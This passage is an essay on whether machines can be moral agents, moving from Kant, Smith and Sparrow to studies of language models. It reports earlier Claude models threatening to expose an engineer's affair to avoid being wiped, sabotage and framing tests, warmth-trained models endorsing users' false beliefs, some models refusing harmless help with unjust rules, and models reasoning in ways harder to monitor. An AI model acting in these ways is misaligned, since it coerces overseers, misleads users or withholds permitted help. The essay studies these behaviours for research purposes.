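4. A computer therefore cannot understand that it *ought* to do anything. It can act according to duty, but not from duty.

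Kant later listed four feelings of this kind: moral feeling, conscience, love of other people and self-respect. He held that nobody has a duty to acquire them, because someone who lacked them could not make sense of duty.

If Schönecker is right, Kant and Smith are closer than they look, but they still differ greatly over the role of feeling. On his reading of Kant, people know through feeling that they must obey the moral law, but use reason to work out what it requires. For Smith, feelings also determine what is right. Under either theory, a machine can reach a verdict without having feelings. A Kantian machine can run the universalisation test, and a Smithian machine can predict what Jan and an impartial spectator would feel.

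The weakest step is the claim that computers have no feelings. Schönecker supports it with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts seem to have left something out. But the same reasoning applies to brains, since Karli would still feel her longing to travel even if someone knew every physical fact about her brain and didn't find the longing among them. The thought experiment may show that we cannot find feelings by inspecting a computer's workings, but it does not show that the computer has none.

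Schönecker admits that if minds evolved from matter, a computer might in principle develop one too. He thinks this is very unlikely because computers are much simpler than brains, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This is a judgement about probability, so it could change as machines change.

Benossi and Bernecker doubt that moral agency in general requires emotions. Psychopaths may be responsible for their actions although their emotions are impaired, while babies have normal emotions and are not responsible for anything. Still, they agree that on Kant's view, a robot whose will could conflict with reason would need some way to experience the moral law as binding.

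### Moral standing and the value of advice

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) bases his objection on the role moral decisions play in a person's life. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

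Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Adam's thinking seems shallow. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own, and he is the one who will feel remorse if it turns out badly, whatever the app said.

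Sparrow thinks the weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound coming from someone who has faced the same choice can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no such experience behind their advice, and it is hard to make sense of a machine whose life is "blighted by guilt". He concludes that machines cannot make ethical decisions, so their designers and users will be responsible for whatever the machines do.

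This is persuasive about Adam, but it does not show that a machine's verdicts will be wrong. Sparrow accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and the sentence on the tea towel may be true. Although he says that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, an adviser who kept recommending fraud would be unreliable, whatever life he had led. Karli's assistant also does not need moral authority to refuse her request. Its refusal protects Jan from the letter even if Karli does not respect its judgment.

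### Empathy without human emotion

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, sets demanding conditions for moral agency but thinks machines could probably meet them:

- **Embodiment.** The agent must affect the physical world, although its "brain" can be somewhere else.
- **Learning.** It must change how it decides in response to its successes and mistakes.
- **Empathy.** It must recognise that others have needs and beliefs, and give them moral weight. It should also be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack before rushing to help.
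- **An aim toward the good.** Its designers must build this in, because it will not appear by itself.

DeBaets does not require human-like consciousness or complete freedom, since human freedom also has limits. By her standards, even an assistant that only writes letters might count as embodied, since Karli's letter would move real money. The fourth condition is important because a swindler could meet most of the others.

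Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, goes further in separating moral ability from feeling. In his account, a machine that could reliably detect the morally relevant features of a situation, such as harms and commitments, and respond appropriately would need to represent other people's goals, predict how its actions would affect them and regulate its behaviour. It could simulate another person's situation without "reliving the experience", provided it gave that person's goals weight for their own sake. Railton compares this to translation, where a machine might translate a wistful line of French poetry well without feeling nostalgia.

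His main example is the corporation. Companies and governments have no unified consciousness or emotions, but they make contracts, hold themselves to rules and plan for the future. People have developed imperfect ways of working with them.

Railton also thinks machines could learn to respond to harms and commitments much as children do. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist an authority's rule if they think it unfair or too harmful, and they give these reasons when asked. Children seem to work much of this out by observing people, in roughly the same way they learn about causes and other minds. If so, a machine might not need a separate moral module, and removing its moral abilities might damage its intelligence too.

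All the agents in these examples have some access to feeling. Corporations consist of people, and an employee's shame may stop a company from breaking a promise. Toddlers have strong emotions too. Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths, whose moral responsiveness is impaired, have trouble with attention and planning. He takes this as a sign that moral and general intelligence develop together, but it is equally compatible with the view that people need certain emotions for both. Railton shows that moral responsiveness involves many abilities that are not feelings, but only experiments on machines could establish whether those abilities are enough without feelings.

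### Agents, instruments and predictors

The objections have different consequences depending on whether the aim is to create a moral agent or a useful instrument.

| Objection | To the machine as an agent | To the machine as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else gave it its rules | Decisive on Kant's account | None, since designers want it to be predictable |
| Making a free being to serve people is wrong | A reason not to make one | Does not apply, because the machine is not free |
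| It cannot feel respect for the moral law | Decisive if only feeling can reveal duty | None, if it applies the rules correctly |
| It has no life behind its words and cannot feel remorse | Decisive if moral decisions must be personal | Weakens its advice more than its refusals |
| It cannot tell who will be harmed | Serious | Equally serious |

A designer should therefore worry most about the last objection, because protecting Jan requires an assistant to notice Jan, but not to be free or have feelings.

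Semler raises an objection that does apply to instruments. Semler argues that a machine could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but that the AI systems of early 2025 lacked the necessary mental states and moral understanding. On this view, handing moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their answers are accurate, because it turns what should have been a moral action into mere behaviour. This seems right about Adam, who should have made up his own mind about his father. The objection is less troubling when an assistant refuses to help with fraud, because Karli still has to decide whether to deceive Jan, and the company that makes the assistant has already decided what it will not help with.

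This debate largely does not apply to a descriptive machine, because it is not presented as an agent. Delphi predicts what people would say about Karli, and its predictions can be accurate even if it is not free and feels nothing.

The drawback of a machine that only predicts people's moral opinions is that it has no moral commitments of its own. It can predict that people would object to a rule, but it cannot itself object because the rule is unfair, as a three-year-old can. Where the majority is wrong, as Sparrow notes it has been about slavery, the machine would predict no objection.

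Pooling people's answers also discards the information that Sparrow thinks gives moral advice its weight. Someone who lost her savings to a friend may know more about false promises than someone who has never lent money, but an ordinary average counts their answers equally. Jury learning could recover some of this knowledge.

Agency matters again once someone lets the predictions control what an assistant does, and so does Talat and colleagues' worry about who is accountable. If the assistant wrote a letter that defrauded Jan, responsibility would fall on Karli, who asked for it, and on the company that chose to act on the predictions.

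## What today's language models show about the three designs

Language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can discuss Karli's letter sensibly, although nobody built them on any of the three designs. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then adjust it, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) compares these stages to absorbing a culture and then responding to social feedback. Both stages make the models somewhat like descriptive machines, because the text and the ratings record what people think.

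The models also have something in common with the Kantian and empathy-based designs. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave, and trains Claude on it. Models can often infer users' feelings from what they write, and several companies train their models to reply warmly.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that until about 2022 he mostly thought technical work on machine ethics was a waste of time. He calls it ludicrous to translate the categorical imperative into a programming language, and gives Lindner and Bentzen's program as an example. He is equally critical of imitating human behaviour and of training machines on opinions about trolley cases. He objects that the machines of the time could not perceive which features of a situation mattered morally.

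This is a fair criticism of the older systems, which all needed someone to tell them that Karli's letter contained a lie. Language models can often detect the lie without being told. But detecting a lie doesn't settle how a model responds to it, and developers can try to influence the response with principles, empathy or people's opinions. Recent experiments provide some evidence about each approach.

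### Teaching principles and reasons

The best evidence about principles comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In one fictional test, Claude works for a company and reads in the company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe Claude. The emails also show that Kyle is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

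Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to behave better. They measured how often it misbehaved in this test and two others, in which it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
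|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row helped only a little, even though the AI refused to misbehave in all of them. To produce the better examples, the researchers told the model writing them to oppose deception, respect rules and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training Claude on the answers, which discussed ethics more than those in the second row.

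The advice in the last row is less like the tests because the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. Each user has a reasonable goal that they could achieve by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. For example, a user might ask whether to lie to a friend to pay for a trip. Claude drafted an answer to each user and then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehaviour was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it.

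Training on advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

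Rathje had complained that developers reward models for good behaviour without teaching them the reasons for it, which parents do teach their children. Kutasov and colleagues tried to supply those reasons. Their results are good evidence that this works better than examples of good behaviour alone, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can also improve its tone, thoroughness and conclusion. The researchers also say they do not know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

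The results do not show that a Kantian machine would work, since Claude did not learn to test maxims for contradictions. Its constitution is a top-down statement of principles, but Claude learns it bottom-up, from many examples and documents. This avoids having to write morality in logic, but loses the guarantee that logic provides. A Kantian machine with the right maxim and facts would forbid Karli's false promise every time, whereas training only makes Claude more likely to refuse.

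Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on blackmail, because teaching reasons may generalise better than teaching cases and still fail in many untested situations.

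In a version of Kutasov and colleagues' sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and that this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The models seem to have learned the principles partly as facts about a character called Claude. A model that behaves well mainly when its name is Claude has a fault similar to the one Singh worried about in people who exempt themselves with maxims like "When my name is John Doe, I will lie".

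OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its results on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. So broad moral training can generalise, but how well seems to depend a good deal on the model and the data.

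### Warm models and false beliefs

A model that sounds caring may be less willing to tell people unwelcome truths. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They had 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

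The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The gap was larger when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness or a false belief.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | About 7 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

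The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 percentage points. When the study appeared in *Nature*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". These figures describe the worse cases, and the average increase on ordinary questions was 7.4 points. That is still serious, because the original models made few mistakes on some of the tests. On average, the error rate rose by about 60%.

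The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and leave the user thinking it could help.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Two models that they trained in the same way on cold, blunt replies did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased its errors, though less consistently. The researchers point out that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. The models may have learned this association between warmth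 and dishonesty from human writing, so training them to sound warm may also have made them more likely to agree with users.

These experiments all come from one team and used models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. They tested a warm style rather than Smith's whole theory. The models were not trained to imagine anyone's situation, and the training included nothing like an impartial spectator. Unlike self-other overlap, it was not meant to change how the models represented other people.

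The result fits Smith's warning about indulgent spectators, and it counts against any design that treats kindness to the user as enough.

The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so warmth might make little difference if Karli plainly asked for help with a fraud. But if she wrote that she was miserable and that Jan was too rich to miss the money, a warm model might be more likely to believe her about Jan, and the letter would then seem less harmful. This is only a guess, because the researchers asked about facts and not about moral decisions, but a machine that misjudges the facts to comfort Karli cannot be fair to Jan.

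Lazar asks what machines could show about sentimentalism, the view held by Smith and others that moral judgement depends on emotion. A machine without feelings that judged well might be a counterexample. But if its moral judgements turned out to depend on internal processes that work like emotions, it might support the theory. The warmth study cannot settle this, because training a model to sound warm reveals little about what its judgements depend on.

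### Tests that compare models with people

Most tests of language models' ethics treat the models as descriptive machines. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the models' moral competence. Fifty-two of them compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Delphi's 92.8% accuracy is a measure of this general kind.

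The survey's main objection, like LaCroix and Luccioni's, is that there is often no single correct answer to compare with. Only 10 of the papers instead tested whether a model's verdict was reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range.

A model can also score well on these tests while misrepresenting a divided population, the problem that Russo and colleagues tried to reduce with Value Kaleidoscope. This problem is harder to avoid when opinions differ between countries. Suppose 70% of people in one country find an action acceptable, but only 40% do in another. If a model answers "acceptable" equally often for both countries, its two errors must add up to at least 30 percentage points, for example 15 points for each. To match both countries, it would have to adjust its answers to each one.

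Only 13 of the papers in the survey examined whether changing a model's instructions could steer it towards a different moral outlook. The theories behind the tests came almost entirely from Western philosophy and psychology. The exceptions included one test based on ancient Sanskrit tales and another based on traditional Chinese culture and contemporary Chinese norms. A good score on most of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model understands moral opinion around the world.

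Snoswell and colleagues also complain that the tests use tidy scenarios, in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. A philosopher's version of Karli's case would have the same defect, because it would state that she does not intend to repay Jan. In a real conversation, she might reveal this in one joke halfway through a long discussion of flights and hotels. By the survey's count, only one paper required models to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information.

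A good adviser would also notice when it needed more information. If Karli asked for a loan letter and mentioned that she had just lost her job, the assistant might ask how she planned to repay the money. Only three of the papers tested whether models could recognise when information was missing.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge a model as people judge one another in a society with many moral views. They would ask whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, its reasons are adequate, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This is a better standard than agreement with a crowd, but someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. If a majority decided, the standard would again be descriptive, and an ancient Greek majority might have accepted infanticide.

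### How good frontier models are at ethics

Lazar's group has since tried to build better tests, and the results are mostly favourable to the models. Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from *practical* competence (acting on them). Most of the group's tests concern analytical competence.

In one early study, from 2025, people and models wrote moral analyses of only 12 cases. Judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant details, the models did somewhat worse relative to the people.

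In a later study, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, a chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists were very similar, except those from a tiny model, which the distractions thoroughly confused. Lazar concludes that this ability "basically seems solved" for written cases, though he allows that the test may be too easy. The test also mainly compares each model's two lists with each other, so a model that overlooked Jan both times would still look stable.

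Lazar's group also re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral cases for which philosophers had written detailed marking criteria. The best models had met only about 60% to 70% of these criteria, but there was no human score to compare this with. Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, and marked the results against the philosophers' versions. The best score was 89%. Some of the philosophers' criteria were ambiguous, and when the researchers made these more precise, the models' scores on the original task improved too.

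This is strong evidence that the best models know which considerations a philosopher would raise about a written case, but not that they would act on those considerations. A model might produce a perfect set of criteria, including honesty, Jan's trust and Karli's wishes, and still write the letter when Karli asked. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models' moral understanding is far ahead of their behaviour.

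Models also have trouble recognising when a rule does not deserve obedience. If a gym let members cancel only in person, at an hour when it was always closed, a sensible assistant would help a member find another way to cancel. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali collected situations in which people wanted help getting round a rule that was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose it. They excluded cases where helping could cause harm, and added cases where refusing would clearly be right.

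OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often when the rule was bad as when a refusal was justified. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests, but also with many that were obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they too sometimes defended bad rules. Lazar blames the way companies train their models to obey rules, which seems to make the models readily enforce other people's rules as well. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it, because their training differs in many other ways.

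A Kantian machine should test whether the principle behind breaking the rule could hold for everyone, and a Smithian one should check whether anybody could fairly resent the rule being broken. A descriptive machine should predict that most people would be happy to help the gym's customer. A model that refuses without evaluating whether the rule is any good fits none of the three designs, even if it would also refuse to write Karli's letter.

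The group's last result concerns coherence, which Lazar thinks is the main remaining difficulty. Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Lazar wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven increasingly attractive versions of a statement. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. They repeatedly asked models to choose between each version and an unrelated statement. A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder's statement more often as it becomes more attractive.

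The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. They did better on subjects close to those that developers cover in alignment training. Lazar suggests that a base model is a mixture of a vast number of possible characters, and that later training makes one of them dominant. On unfamiliar subjects, the model may revert to the mixture.

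If he is right, a model's moral outlook could change with the subject. It would answer familiar questions as one fairly consistent character, but its answers to strange ones would be more like random samples from many people. His group has not yet tested this explanation. It would fit Lindsey's remark about training that changes behaviour only in narrow contexts, and it would weaken the hope that a good character will protect a model in situations its developers never considered.

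### Why a good answer does not reveal the reasoning

Suppose an assistant refuses to write Karli's letter and explains that deceiving Jan would be wrong. All three designs would produce this refusal, so the refusal does not show which of them, if any, the model resembles. It could result from considering what would happen if everyone lied, from imagining Jan's hurt, or from having learned that people disapprove of fraud. It could also result from a tendency to refuse anything that looks like breaking a rule.

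A model's explanation is not much more help, because models combine several kinds of reason. After training on advice, one of Kutasov and colleagues' models decided against blackmailing Kyle. One reason it gave was that blackmail would manipulate him through threats, which sounds like Kant's Formula of Humanity. It also cited the risk of setting a precedent for other AIs, which is a little like the universalisation test, and its own integrity, which is closer to virtue ethics. Rathje had hypothesised, but not tested, that models may learn two conflicting ideas, that people's value is beyond comparison and that fairness requires comparing groups. He suggested that the wording of a prompt may determine which one they apply.

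A model can also produce a convincing explanation that had no effect on its decision. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justifications were the real grounds for the verdicts. Lazar observes that current models can easily invent a justification for either side of a question. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching reasons improved behaviour, but they say that by "reasoning" they mean the explanation a user sees, not the model's internal reasoning.

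One way to learn more is to change the case and see whether the verdict changes with it.

| Change to Karli's case | Design most likely to change its verdict |
|---|---|
| Most people in her town approve of cheating rich friends | A descriptive machine trained on the town's opinions |
| Friends would keep lending even if everyone lied about repaying | A Kantian machine that looks for a practical contradiction |
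| Jan secretly hopes Karli will keep the money as a gift | A Smithian machine, which would still dislike Karli's motive but find less for Jan to resent |

If a model's verdict changed only in the first case, that would suggest it was following opinion. If it never changed, the model might be applying a fixed rule against deception. Such tests would need many different stories, because a model trained on a lot of philosophy may recognise a famous argument and give the expected response.

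Researchers can also try to examine a model's internal workings. This is becoming more important because, as Lindsey reports, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

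*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method for describing a model's internal activity in ordinary language. If the method described a model as thinking about Jan's feelings before refusing Karli, that would be better evidence of empathy than a sympathetic refusal. But the description could be wrong, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Even if the description were right, the thought about Jan might not have affected the refusal. To find out, researchers would have to suppress that part of the model's activity and see whether the model then agreed to write the letter.
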